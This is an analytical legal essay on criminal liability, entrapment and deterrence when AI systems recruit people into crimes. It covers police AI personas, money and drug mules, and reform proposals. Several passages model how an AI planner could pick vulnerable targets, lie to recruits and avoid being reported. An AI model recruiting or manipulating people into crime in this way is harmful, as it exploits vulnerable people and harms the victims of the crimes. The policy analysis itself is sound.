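An AI trying to induce a crime would have several advantages over the postal inspectors. It could write to its target every day, while the inspectors forgot about Jacobson for more than a year. It could also adjust its approach after every reply and drop whatever wasn't working. The inspector writing as "Carl Long" mirrored Jacobson's interests by hand, and Jacobson stopped writing after two letters. The informer in *Sherman* met a recovering addict by chance, but an AI that talks to thousands of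 people could wait until one of them became vulnerable, for example by losing his job.

None of this weakens the first reason for denying a defense to people tempted by private parties. Acquitting the recruit would not discipline anyone, least of all an AI that can't be punished.

The second reason is weaker. A person whom an AI tempts for months can still refuse, and he knows what he is choosing unless the AI has also changed his beliefs or values. But giving in shows less about his character if the AI tried hundreds of approaches and kept the one that worked. That is a reason for a lighter sentence, but hardly for an acquittal when someone else has been hurt.

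Courts also developed the rule when private temptation on this scale was uncommon. In *United States v. Morris*, Posner (2008) quotes the legal scholar Dru Stevenson, who argued that private entrapment used to be rare because few people had the resources to organize it, and that the internet had changed this. AI reduces the resources needed much further.

The greater danger may be to the limits on the police. Lord Nicholls judged police conduct by whether it was "no more than might be expected from others in the circumstances". If criminals start using AI to court recruits for months, police could argue that they are only doing the same. Posner's rule could also weaken. Pickard was harmless because he had no expertise or underworld contacts, but an AI could supply both. A prosecutor could then say that almost anyone with a bank account is in a position to launder money. Prosecutors should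 at least have to show that criminals' AIs approach people like the defendant.

### Four possible senders

Suppose a man receives months of AI-written messages urging him to move stolen money, and he eventually agrees. His legal position depends on who the AI was working for, which he probably can't tell.

If the police ran the AI, entrapment law should apply just as if an officer had typed the messages. It already covers informers who aren't government employees, so the police probably can't avoid it by using software. If the man passed the offer on to a friend, the friend might have a defense too, since *Hollingsworth* extends it to people the government reaches through someone it has entrapped. The length of the conversation would also matter. In *United States v. Anderson* (2022), a man had exchanged hundreds of messages with an FBI agent who pretended to be a woman of 18 and later a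 girl of 15, and the Seventh Circuit held that he was entitled to have a jury consider entrapment.

American police have been buying AI personas, but there is little evidence of what they have achieved. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in April 2025 that departments near the Mexican border were paying a company called Massive Blue hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a system of AI personas that message suspects. According to Liberty Nation, the personas included a 14-year-old boy, a pimp and a college protester. Criminal Legal News reported that the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had spent nearly half a million dollars and made no arrests after six months. A company was still offering such personas to departments across the country in August 2026, according to KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First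 Amendment issues*.

Most arrests that reporters have documented involve AI-generated pictures rather than AI-written conversation. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a Michigan officer who put an AI-generated photograph of a teenage boy on a dating app and wrote the messages herself. Police arrested a school maintenance worker who, according to the officer's affidavit, drove to meet the boy. In Connecticut, an officer used software to look 14 on video. A fake picture makes little difference to entrapment because police have long posed as children. The main question is still who suggested the crime and how hard they pushed.

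No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI persona entrapped someone. When one does, it will need the complete message log. Criminal Legal News has raised the concern that police might not disclose that an AI was involved. Defense lawyers should also ask how many other people the persona approached and how many agreed. If it drew in many people with no history of crime, that would be unusually direct evidence of the "substantial risk" that the Model Penal Code describes.

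In 2013 the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes used a computer-generated girl called Sweetie to talk to men online, as Cole recounts. A modern version could hold the conversations by itself. If a private organizer reported one of the men to the police, he would normally have no defense under *Manzella* or *TL*, unless the police had directed the operation closely enough to make the organizer their agent. But Burnett distinguished the *TL* sting from "badgering" someone into a crime, so an English court might make a rare exception for a private sting and halt the prosecution if an AI had pressed a reluctant man for months.

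In *Morris*, a mother posed as a 15-year-old online after a 48-year-old man tried to contact her daughter. Judge Posner upheld the man's conviction and said that the way to discourage private stings is to prosecute people who encourage crimes, not to free the guilty people they encouraged. The owner of an AI that badgers people to commit crimes therefore has good reason to be careful, because a few words of encouragement can be enough for liability.

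If a criminal used the AI to recruit the man, both are guilty. The man may get a somewhat lighter sentence for resisting at first, but the messages would also show that he had plenty of time to go to the police.

If nobody directed the AI and it chose him while pursuing some goal of its own, he still has no defense, and Posner's remedy of prosecuting the tempter is unavailable. He could go to prison when a man whom the police had entrapped would not, even if both men received the same messages, hesitated for just as long and did the same thing.

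## Whether punishment deters drug couriers, money mules and terrorist recruits

Imprisoning the tempted man might still do some good if it led others to refuse similar offers. Criminologists call this *deterrence*, the prevention of crime through fear of punishment. They have studied it for decades, but mostly for ordinary street crime and rarely for people who carry out tasks for a planner they have never met.

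The certainty, severity and speed of a punishment might each deter people. Certainty seems to matter most. A review from NSI (2024) ranks speed second and severity last. In *Deterrence*, Nagin makes the narrower claim that the evidence supports a deterrent effect only for the certainty of getting caught, and that there is little evidence on whether conviction or prison must follow.

Nagin relies partly on five studies of the threat of prison. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with only one serious conviction. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. In another study, young men expected a greater risk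 of jail for car theft once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. The threat worked most clearly in an experiment where people with unpaid fines faced a short but almost certain spell in jail if they didn't pay, and many paid. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, if any.

Putting more police on the street reduces crime, but this may not help much with online recruits, who can accept a job by phone without encountering an officer. Nagin thinks officers deter people mainly by being present where a crime might happen, and finds little evidence that better investigation afterward has the same effect. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected.

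Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the risk. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, a review in the *Annual Review of Criminology* (volume 5, 2022), finds that people know the legal penalties only roughly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. Strong emotion or social pressure can weaken the effect of perceived risk on behavior. A planner can exploit this by telling a recruit that nobody gets caught, then rushing him.

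Mears and Stafford (2026) argue in *Deterrence* that researchers know little about when legal sanctions deter, because certainty, severity and speed always occur together and most studies examine them one at a time. A long sentence might deter people much more where capture is likely than where it is rare. This is a good reason not to say that severity never matters, but it gives little support to long sentences where recruits do not expect to be caught.

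### Drug couriers

A drug courier, or "mule", carries drugs across a border for someone else. *Drug ‘mules’* (2011), published by the Sentencing Council for England and Wales, describes interviews with twelve women in English prisons, most of whom had brought in cocaine. Most of the women said they hadn't known about the drugs, though several had been suspicious and one had asked a friend whether she would be carrying any. Another knew that her package was illegal but thought it held something less harmful. Almost half had expected to be paid, with amounts ranging from about £2,000 to £4,400. A relative, a friend or a friend of a friend had usually been involved in the arrangements.

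A few of the women had set out to smuggle drugs, mostly because they were desperate for money. One needed money for legal fees to win custody of her son, who had been kidnapped. She agreed to carry five kilograms of cocaine for about £2,600 and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. She hadn't heard of anyone getting caught and said she wouldn't have gone if she had expected to be. Another thought that officials would just send her home, or that she could bribe or blackmail them into doing so. The women had given little thought to how long a sentence they might get.

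These accounts fit Nagin's conclusion, but they are weak evidence for it. Nobody checked them, and a prisoner has a reason to say that she didn't know. The interviews also missed anyone whom the threat of prison had deterred. The criminologist Jennifer Fleetwood's research with imprisoned traffickers in Ecuador has the same limitation. Fleetwood, Radcliffe and Stevens cite it in *Shorter sentences for drug mules* as evidence that organizers commonly use threats to control couriers, including those who took the job for profit.

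Governments usually justify long sentences for trafficking as a deterrent. Fleetwood, in *Sentencing reform for drug trafficking in England and Wales*, notes that penalties worldwide range from 8 to 30 years in prison and can include death. Before 2012, English judges sentenced couriers mainly by the weight of the drugs and were supposed to ignore most personal circumstances, apparently for fear that traffickers would recruit vulnerable people if such people received lighter sentences. This reasoning holds only if sentence length affects whether vulnerable people accept the job, and the interviews suggest that it hardly does.

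In February 2012 a new guideline required judges to consider the offender's role as well as the weight of the drugs. The average sentence for importing the most serious class of drugs, which includes cocaine and heroin, fell from about 90 months to 72 in 2012, then rose to 85 in 2013. These averages include organizers. Among people in the "lesser" role meant for couriers, 73% received four years or less, but about 10% of couriers still got very long sentences because they had carried so much. The Sentencing Council later found the same fall and rise, and suggested that the courts might have been seeing more serious cases.

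If long sentences had deterred people from carrying drugs, shorter ones should have led more people to do it. No study appears to have tested this. Convictions for importing the most serious drugs fell from 707 in 2004 to 340 in 2013, but the fall began years before the guideline. Seizures were falling too, so convictions may have fallen only because customs officers were finding less. Fleetwood and colleagues also cite an argument that couriers carry too small a share of the drugs for their arrests to affect price or availability. The guideline's effect on supply is therefore unknown, and any effect would be hard to detect because the average sentence fell only briefly.

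### Money mules

A money mule moves criminal money for someone else, usually through their own bank account. The British fraud prevention service Cifas reports in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) that its members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. About 57% of cases involved people under 30, and 17% involved people under 21.

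The increase is probably smaller than it looks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of it to better detection and a new reporting category introduced in 2025. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counted over 22,000 cases in that category in 2025. If the two sets of figures are comparable, there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025 and over 14,000 in the second, which would mean the number has since fallen slightly.

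A mule's chance of arrest is low. Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) reports that 36 police forces in England and Wales recorded 14,493 arrests and 7,735 charges for money laundering of every kind in the five years to January 2025. That is about 2,900 arrests a year, compared with 22,000 mule cases on one database in 2025. Courts convicted only 420 people aged 18 to 24 in those five years. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* describes an international operation in 2023 that identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters but led to only 1,013 arrests.

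Banks can act faster than courts. They close accounts and record fraud markers, which can make it hard to get a job or a home. This is probably the closest mules come to facing a quick and likely punishment, but it deters only those who know about it in advance. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 people who had been money mules for *Lived experiences of money muling*, a British government study, and 30% reported no consequences.

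Many people don't know that money muling is a crime. In a poll of 2,233 adults that Jeffreson and colleagues cite, only 18% recognized three examples of muling as illegal, and among those aged 16 to 24 it was 12%. In one example, a woman gives an organization access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission, which 37% of people called illegal and 36% called legal. Trust also made people less careful. In the survey of mules, 80% of the jobs came from someone they knew, online or in person, and some of the nine former mules who gave longer interviews had thought they were doing a friend a favor.

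The people interviewed for the study recommended that awareness campaigns talk about losing a bank account or being refused a mortgage, because criminality can seem abstract. Nagin similarly suggests that the social and economic consequences of an arrest may deter people more than the sentence. But the study collected opinions about campaigns and didn't test one. It also had few participants, and all nine interviewees said they hadn't known what they were doing. No published study appears to isolate the effect of prosecutions on how many people become mules.

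### Terrorists and paid saboteurs

Punishment and other harsh responses to political violence can provoke more of it, an effect criminologists call *backlash*. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six major British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992 and found more support for backlash than for deterrence. Only one measure, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks.

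In an earlier study of airline hijackings, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) found that security measures such as metal detectors reduced hijackings by ordinary criminals but had no clear effect on those by terrorists. Neither study isolates the effect of prison sentences on individual recruits. In Northern Ireland, for example, the government used soldiers, curfews and detention without trial, which affected whole communities.

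Many recent saboteurs work for pay from strangers rather than for a cause, so they are more like money mules than IRA members. A Ukrainian teenager who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 had been promised €10,000 and an old BMW, according to Lithuanian prosecutors. Backlash is less likely among people who don't care about the cause. The heavy sentences for the Leyton warehouse fire may have deterred some recruits like him, but nobody has measured this.

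Ukraine's experience suggests that severe penalties aren't enough to deter recruits. Wartime sabotage there can carry a life sentence, yet the security service has arrested hundreds of people, many of them teenagers, accused of arson and bombings for Russian handlers. In March 2025, a bomb that two teenagers were carrying in Ivano-Frankivsk exploded and killed one of them. Ukrainian officials said the handlers had set it off remotely. Knowing that a handler might kill them would give recruits a stronger reason to refuse than any prison sentence could.

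Planners can also choose recruits whom the law punishes least. Swedish gangs have hired children under 15, traditionally the age of criminal responsibility in Sweden, to carry out shootings and bombings. Longer sentences for older recruits may give gangs another reason to look for younger ones. The Florida study gives little reason to expect that adult penalties would have much effect on teenagers.

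### Finding someone else

Even a punishment that deters a recruit may not prevent the crime. If a plan depends on a guard who has the only key, his refusal can stop it, but if almost any adult with a bank account will do, the planner can ask somebody else. Arresting a courier has the same weakness, because the planner can recruit another.

Recruits aren't always easy to replace, however. A study by We Fight Fraud quotes the researchers Florêncio and Herley, who argued in 2010 that "making mule recruitment even harder" was the only effective way to reduce online fraud. They reasoned that criminals already had more stolen account details than they could use and were held back by a shortage of mules. If that is still true, every potential mule who refuses reduces fraud a little. But an AI that can approach thousands of people might end the shortage, and the argument would then no longer apply.

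Penalties can also make recruits more expensive, because people want more money for a bigger risk. A planner with a small budget might then be unable to afford them. The extra expense matters less in cocaine smuggling, where doubling a courier's £3,000 fee adds little to the cost of a load worth tens of thousands of pounds per kilogram.

### Evidence on AI persuasion

An AI could find replacements more easily if it were good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems changed political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional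 canvassers.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more claims, whether or not they were accurate. It did no better than the debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop would matter much less to a planner who needs a parcel moved the next day than to a political campaign.

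Persuasion is far weaker if the AI has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For one group, it quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, that group's support had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points. About 40% of the people assigned to the quiet arguments never saw one, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make the arguments more likely.

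These studies tested persuasion about politics and donations, not recruitment for a crime. Participants had agreed to talk to a stranger or use a chatbot, and the donors risked at most £1 and no prison time. Nobody has measured how many people would commit a serious crime because an AI asked them to, and an ethical experiment could hardly do so. Still, the results suggest a problem for the planner. It may wait weeks for a natural opening, but an open offer gives the person something to report.

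### How many people a planner must ask

A calculation shows why reports matter. If a planner needs five recruits and 1% of the people it approaches accept, it will have to approach about 500 people. If harsher penalties cut acceptance to 0.1%, it will have to approach about 5,000. A human planner might then give up, but an AI could probably send that many messages in a day.

Now suppose that 1 person in 1,000 reports the approach, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.999 to the power of the number of people approached. With 500 approaches, the chance of at least one report is about 39%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. The planner still gets its five recruits, but somebody has almost certainly warned the police or the platform.

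For simplicity, these figures and the table assume that the planner makes exactly the expected number of approaches. If it instead stops as soon as it has five recruits, the number of approaches varies with luck, and the chances become about 38% and 97%. All the rates are invented because no study has measured them.

| Assumption | Share who accept | Share who report | People approached | Chance of at least one report |
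|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 39% |
| Penalties cut acceptance tenfold | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | Over 99% |
| Penalties cut acceptance and reporting tenfold | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 39% |
| Penalties only halve acceptance | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Penalties halve acceptance and cut reporting fivefold | 0.5% | 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Planner chooses its targets well | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
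| Acceptance unchanged, reporting ten times as common | 1% | 1 in 100 | 500 | Over 99% |

The result depends almost entirely on how often people report compared with how often they accept. If penalties deter reporting and accepting equally, the planner is no more likely to be reported than before. If they deter reporting more, they help the planner, and its risk in the table drops from 39% to 18%.

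Professionals told Jeffreson and colleagues that money mules may not come forward because they fear losing their bank accounts and don't know whether the authorities will treat them as victims or criminals. People who refuse the first message have little to fear from reporting it. Those who have already moved a payment know much more about the scheme, but by reporting it they could be confessing to a crime.

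Good targeting is an even bigger problem. A planner that studies people's posts and picks those who are lonely, in debt or easily flattered might need to approach only 50 people, and it might avoid those who seem likely to call the police. Better persuasion would also make a report less likely. If an AI tripled the acceptance rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, roughly the advantage AI had over canvassers in raising donations, the chance of a report would fall from over 99% to about 81%.

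The calculation also assumes that every report is useful, which is optimistic. An officer may see nothing significant in a report that a stranger offered someone $50 to photograph a building. If the police follow up only one report in ten, the chance that they act on at least one of the 5,000 approaches falls back to 39%. On the other hand, a platform may detect thousands of similar messages even if nobody complains. Software that scans for suspicious offers could do online what Nagin thinks police officers do on the street.

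### The ignorant, the desperate and the willing

Fear of punishment can't stop people from committing a crime if they don't know they are committing one. At most, it might make someone who suspects something open a suitcase or ask another question. Even that requires some knowledge of the warning signs, which many money mules lack. A warning from the bank just before a transfer would probably help them more than a longer maximum sentence, though this would need testing.

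Desperate people may know the risk and take it anyway. The woman who needed money to get her son back said she would have refused if she had expected to get caught, so a visible risk of capture might deter some people like her, but adding two years to the sentence probably wouldn't. Mears and Stafford suggest that making lawful choices more rewarding can also deter crime, which in her case might have meant help with legal fees. The threat of prison is weaker still for trafficked workers, whose captors may beat them the same day for refusing.

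Punishment is most likely to deter willing recruits who know the job is a crime and only want the money. They have time to weigh the fee against the risk, and news that the police have caught people doing the same job may change their minds. The research gives no reason to stop prosecuting them. But deterring most of them may not stop an AI that can approach thousands of people. If 999 in 1,000 refuse and none of them reports the offer, an AI that approaches 5,000 people can still expect to recruit five.

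## Proposals to close the gaps

Some proposals would lead to more recruits being convicted, but that won't prevent much crime if an AI can always find another recruit. Others would give recruits a reason to report or more information about the job, or would hold someone else responsible for the harm.

### Strict liability and a duty of care

Krook proposes strict liability for taskers over "common knowledge risks", so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what a tasker knew. The paper doesn't specify which offenses this would cover or what counts as common knowledge. The change would mainly affect unaware and deceived recruits, since prosecutors can often convict suspicious and willing ones already.

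Suppose an AI agent pays someone $10 to photograph a building, and the photo helps a burglar break in. If the relevant risk is that AI agents sometimes break the law, the photographer is guilty, as is anyone whose errand for an AI turns out to be part of a crime. If the risk has to concern a particular kind of job, such as lending out a bank account, a money mule is guilty but the photographer isn't. However, many British adults don't recognize money muling as illegal, so even that risk is hardly common knowledge.

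Krook argues that strict liability makes people vigilant, deters them and assigns commercial risks. These reasons come from industries such as chemical manufacturing, where a company can inspect its pipes and buy insurance. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), the Privy Council in London quashed a Singapore court's conviction of a man who had stayed in Singapore after a minister banned him. Nobody had told him about the ban. The Privy Council held that strict liability makes sense only if the defendant could have done something to help ensure compliance with the law. The photographer can't inspect the AI's plan. His only sure precaution is to refuse all work from AI agents, which a worker who needs the $10 for food can't easily do.

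A supporter could reply that the penalty might be a small fine, with a defense for workers who took sensible precautions. But an offense with that defense punishes carelessness, which makes it similar to Krook's other proposal.

Krook expects courts to develop a duty for taskers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, including checking that an agent isn't giving illegal orders, making errors or otherwise acting unlawfully. A tasker who accepted a huge transfer of money without checking would be negligent. This duty would mostly be a matter of civil law. A court could order a careless tasker to compensate a victim, but couldn't convict him of theft without proof of dishonesty. English judges no longer create new crimes, so a general offense of carrying out tasks carelessly would need an Act of Parliament.

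Manslaughter is an exception because a person can commit it through gross negligence, but even there a duty to ask questions might change little. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he later died of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly. A tasker who failed to ask about a parcel could make the same argument.

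The photographer would meet a duty of reasonable care by reading his listing, since nothing in it was suspicious. The duty would be harder on the poor worker if the law held her to the standard of a reasonable person, which takes no account of how badly she needs the fee. One solution is to require only that she ask a question when she sees one of a few warning signs the platform has explained to her, since asking is little burden. This narrower duty seems a fair basis for compensation, though a victim would rarely collect much from someone who takes $10 jobs. It would also prevent few crimes, because an AI can answer her question with a convincing lie.

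### An offense of assisting an AI

Neither of Krook's reforms is aimed at the lookout who knows that an AI is about to burn down a warehouse and helps it anyway. He may escape conviction because no person committed arson. A legislature could deal with him directly by making it an offense to help an AI system cause a harm if:

1. the helper knows or believes that the system will do the harmful act; and
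2. the helper would have been guilty of a crime if he had done that act himself, with the knowledge and intentions he had.

The second condition makes it unnecessary to decide whether a machine can be dishonest or intend anything. England's offenses of assisting crime already work similarly when the person who acts lacks a guilty mind.

The statute should also state that it applies whether or not a person directed the system. Otherwise prosecutors would have to prove that the AI acted alone, which could be as hard as proving that somebody gave it orders. With this provision, a lookout in an arson could no longer go free merely because the messages showing who wanted the fire had disappeared. Preventing that outcome may be more useful than closing the gap itself, which is narrow.

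The Law Commission points out that a gap in liability isn't always a fault in the law, since many harms happen without anyone committing a crime. It says the question is whether the gap is unsatisfactory, given what criminal liability is for. This gap seems unsatisfactory, because the lookout has the same intention and does the same thing as any other arsonist's lookout.

A version that covers recklessness is much harder to defend, because a helper's guilt would often depend on whether the customer turned out to be software. It would convict a courier who realized there was some risk that he was helping with a crime and unreasonably carried on. It could also catch a clerk who rented out a van despite some doubts. Either of them would often be innocent on the same facts if the customer had been a human burglar, because the ordinary law on helpers usually requires more than awareness of a risk.

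Supporters of a recklessness offense could answer that an AI can put thousands of helpers who have doubts to work, and that there may be nobody else to punish. But having nobody else to punish doesn't make a helper more blameworthy, and the people most likely to carry on despite their doubts are those who can least afford to turn down a job. A legislature that wants such an offense should limit it to helping to cause death or serious injury, and allow a defense of acting reasonably.

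### Leniency for recruits who report

Competition authorities have long offered immunity to companies that report their own cartels, which are secret agreements to fix prices or divide up markets. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company to come forward before an investigation, unless that company had led the cartel or forced others to join. Applications rose from about one a year to at least one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that the number of cartels discovered rose just after the change and then fell below its earlier level. This pattern would fit a policy that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that stayed secret.

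An immunity scheme for recruits should be open to everyone who reports in time, not only the first. Promising immunity to the first company to report works against cartels because each member fears that another will report before it. Cartel members also have lawyers, know one another and hold documents about the whole cartel. Recruits who have never met have no such fear of being beaten to it, and each holds a different piece of the plan, which may be only an address.

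American laws on drug overdoses are a closer comparison, because they deal with frightened individuals. Most states protect people who call for help during an overdose from prosecution for possessing drugs. A 2021 review of the research by the US Government Accountability Office found a pattern of lower opioid death rates in states with these laws, though the studies had limitations and public awareness of the laws varied widely.

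Under English money laundering law, a person who starts moving money without suspecting anything can avoid liability by reporting it on his own initiative, as soon as practicable after he becomes suspicious (Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, section 338). Parliament could extend that rule to other tasks that recruits are given. Prosecutors can grant informants immunity case by case, but a recruit deciding whether to call the police can't be sure of getting it.

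A wider scheme might give immunity to recruits who report before the harm happens, hand over their fee and messages, and haven't hurt anyone. Those who report later could get a shorter sentence. The scheme would help people who become suspicious halfway through and willing recruits who change their minds. It could also help recruits under threat, although they may need protection more than immunity. Unaware recruits have committed no crime, but a clear promise of immunity might make them less afraid to report.

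Willing recruits might abuse the scheme by taking part and confessing only if things went wrong. Requiring them to report before the harm occurs would prevent much of this. An AI planner could try to exploit the scheme by telling recruits that they can always report later, but this would also tell them the best way to stop its plan. False confessions may be a bigger problem, since an AI could send the police thousands of them.

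Even a modest response could matter. If a plan needs five recruits and each has a one-in-five chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. The one-in-five rate is invented, like those in the earlier calculation, but these reports would come from people who know something about the plan. The scheme would have to involve banks as well as prosecutors to get such reports, because money mules also fear losing their accounts.

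### Telling recruits more

Recruits can also avoid crimes if they know more about who is hiring them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule applies whether or not the law classes the system as high-risk, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. An agent that messages a worker about a job seems to be covered, but a listing it posts through a web form is less certain, because the worker may only read it.

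A truthful label would improve on RentAHuman's records, which listed almost every customer as human. The experiments on obeying machines suggest that the label might also make some workers refuse an AI's orders, but wouldn't make them less open to its advice.

The label would rarely affect a recruit's guilt, because it gives no information about the crime. It could even help a guilty lookout fight a charge of attempted arson, because he would have known he wasn't helping a human arsonist. The new assistance offense would cover him either way.

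Identifying the person behind the agent would be more useful. Krook discusses proposals to give each agent an ID that leads back to its user. One proposal would group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that can make contracts and pay fines. Krook objects that a user could replace a banned agent with a new one under a new ID. Some models can also be used without an account. For a tasker, though, the main benefit is that the police would have someone else to question. They might also find records showing that the AI had lied to the tasker. The platform could hold the user's name without showing it to workers.

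A planner could get around a registration rule for AI agents by paying someone to register an agent in their own name. Platforms could make that harder by refusing payments from unregistered agents, and the person who registered would at least know that they had lied. But that person might also be poor and badly informed, so the rule would give planners another reason to recruit such people.

Platforms could also screen listings. The rules that researchers tested on RentAHuman were applied to each listing separately. But a platform can see all of a customer's jobs, which no worker can, and might notice that three errands concern the same woman. If it warned the next worker, that worker would know enough to refuse, and would find it much harder to claim ignorance after carrying on. A planner could respond by using several accounts or platforms. Honest workers would also lose some jobs to false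 alarms, and might wrongly assume that any listing that passed was safe.

### Making the deployer answer

The online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. This would include criminal liability, even if nobody at the company intended the crime. Prosecutors could then charge someone other than the tasker.

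The proposal could, however, make taskers easier to convict. If a statute treats a company as having set fire to the warehouse, the lookout could be convicted of aiding that offense. A legislature that wanted to spare minor recruits would have to exempt them expressly.

One commenter replied that a dog's owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but that treating the owner as the biter would be "deranged". The post's author answered that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that convicted companies usually pay fines. Others objected that companies could use shell companies to avoid liability, while an individual running an AI at home might go to prison. Fining the deployer for failing to prevent the harm would avoid most of these problems, and wouldn't create an offense that the tasker could have aided.

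The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the duty to prevent harm should fall on those best able to prevent it. The committee was criticizing AI developers for passing liability on to the businesses that use their systems, not discussing crime. But on the same principle, a tasker who sees only one errand should be the last to bear that duty.

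The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products and to add online marketplaces to those who may be liable for defective products. Victims can claim under product liability rules without proving fault, so the reform could get them compensated without a tasker's conviction. Prosecutors could still charge the tasker. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

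### What lawmakers have done

Texas and the European Union have both banned some AI systems that push people toward harmful acts, but neither ban changes whether a recruit is guilty. The Texas ban is in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*). The EU ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act and has applied since February 2025.

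| | Texas | EU, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite self-harm, harm to others or crime | AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's vulnerabilities, to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| Must someone intend the result? | Yes | No, the effect on behavior can be enough |
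| Maximum penalty | Civil penalty of $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, or $40,000 a day for one that continues | Fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Effect on a recruit's guilt | None | None |

The Texas ban wouldn't cover an agent that recruited people against its user's and developer's wishes, because nobody would have intended the recruitment. Only the state attorney general can enforce the ban, and must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem. The Act also requires disclosure that some systems are AI, but only by government agencies and health care providers. This requirement wouldn't help a tasker, because the Act's definition of a consumer leaves out people acting in the course of their work.

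Article 5 is broader. The vulnerabilities it lists include a person's "specific social or economic situation", so it could cover an AI that picked out people in debt. If a regulator found that a company's chatbot had manipulated a recruit in this way, his lawyer could use the finding to ask for a lighter sentence, but the recruit would still need an ordinary defense to be acquitted.

England has no equivalent reform under way. The Law Commission's 2025 paper on AI mentions criminal liability for what AI systems do as a possible future project, but it is not among the ten new projects in the commission's *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025). The project most likely to affect whether a recruit is guilty is on the insanity defense. In a 2013 discussion paper, the commission suggested replacing that defense with a test that would also excuse people whose medical condition left them wholly unable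 to control their actions. That might help a few recruits whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced, but not a sane person it had persuaded.
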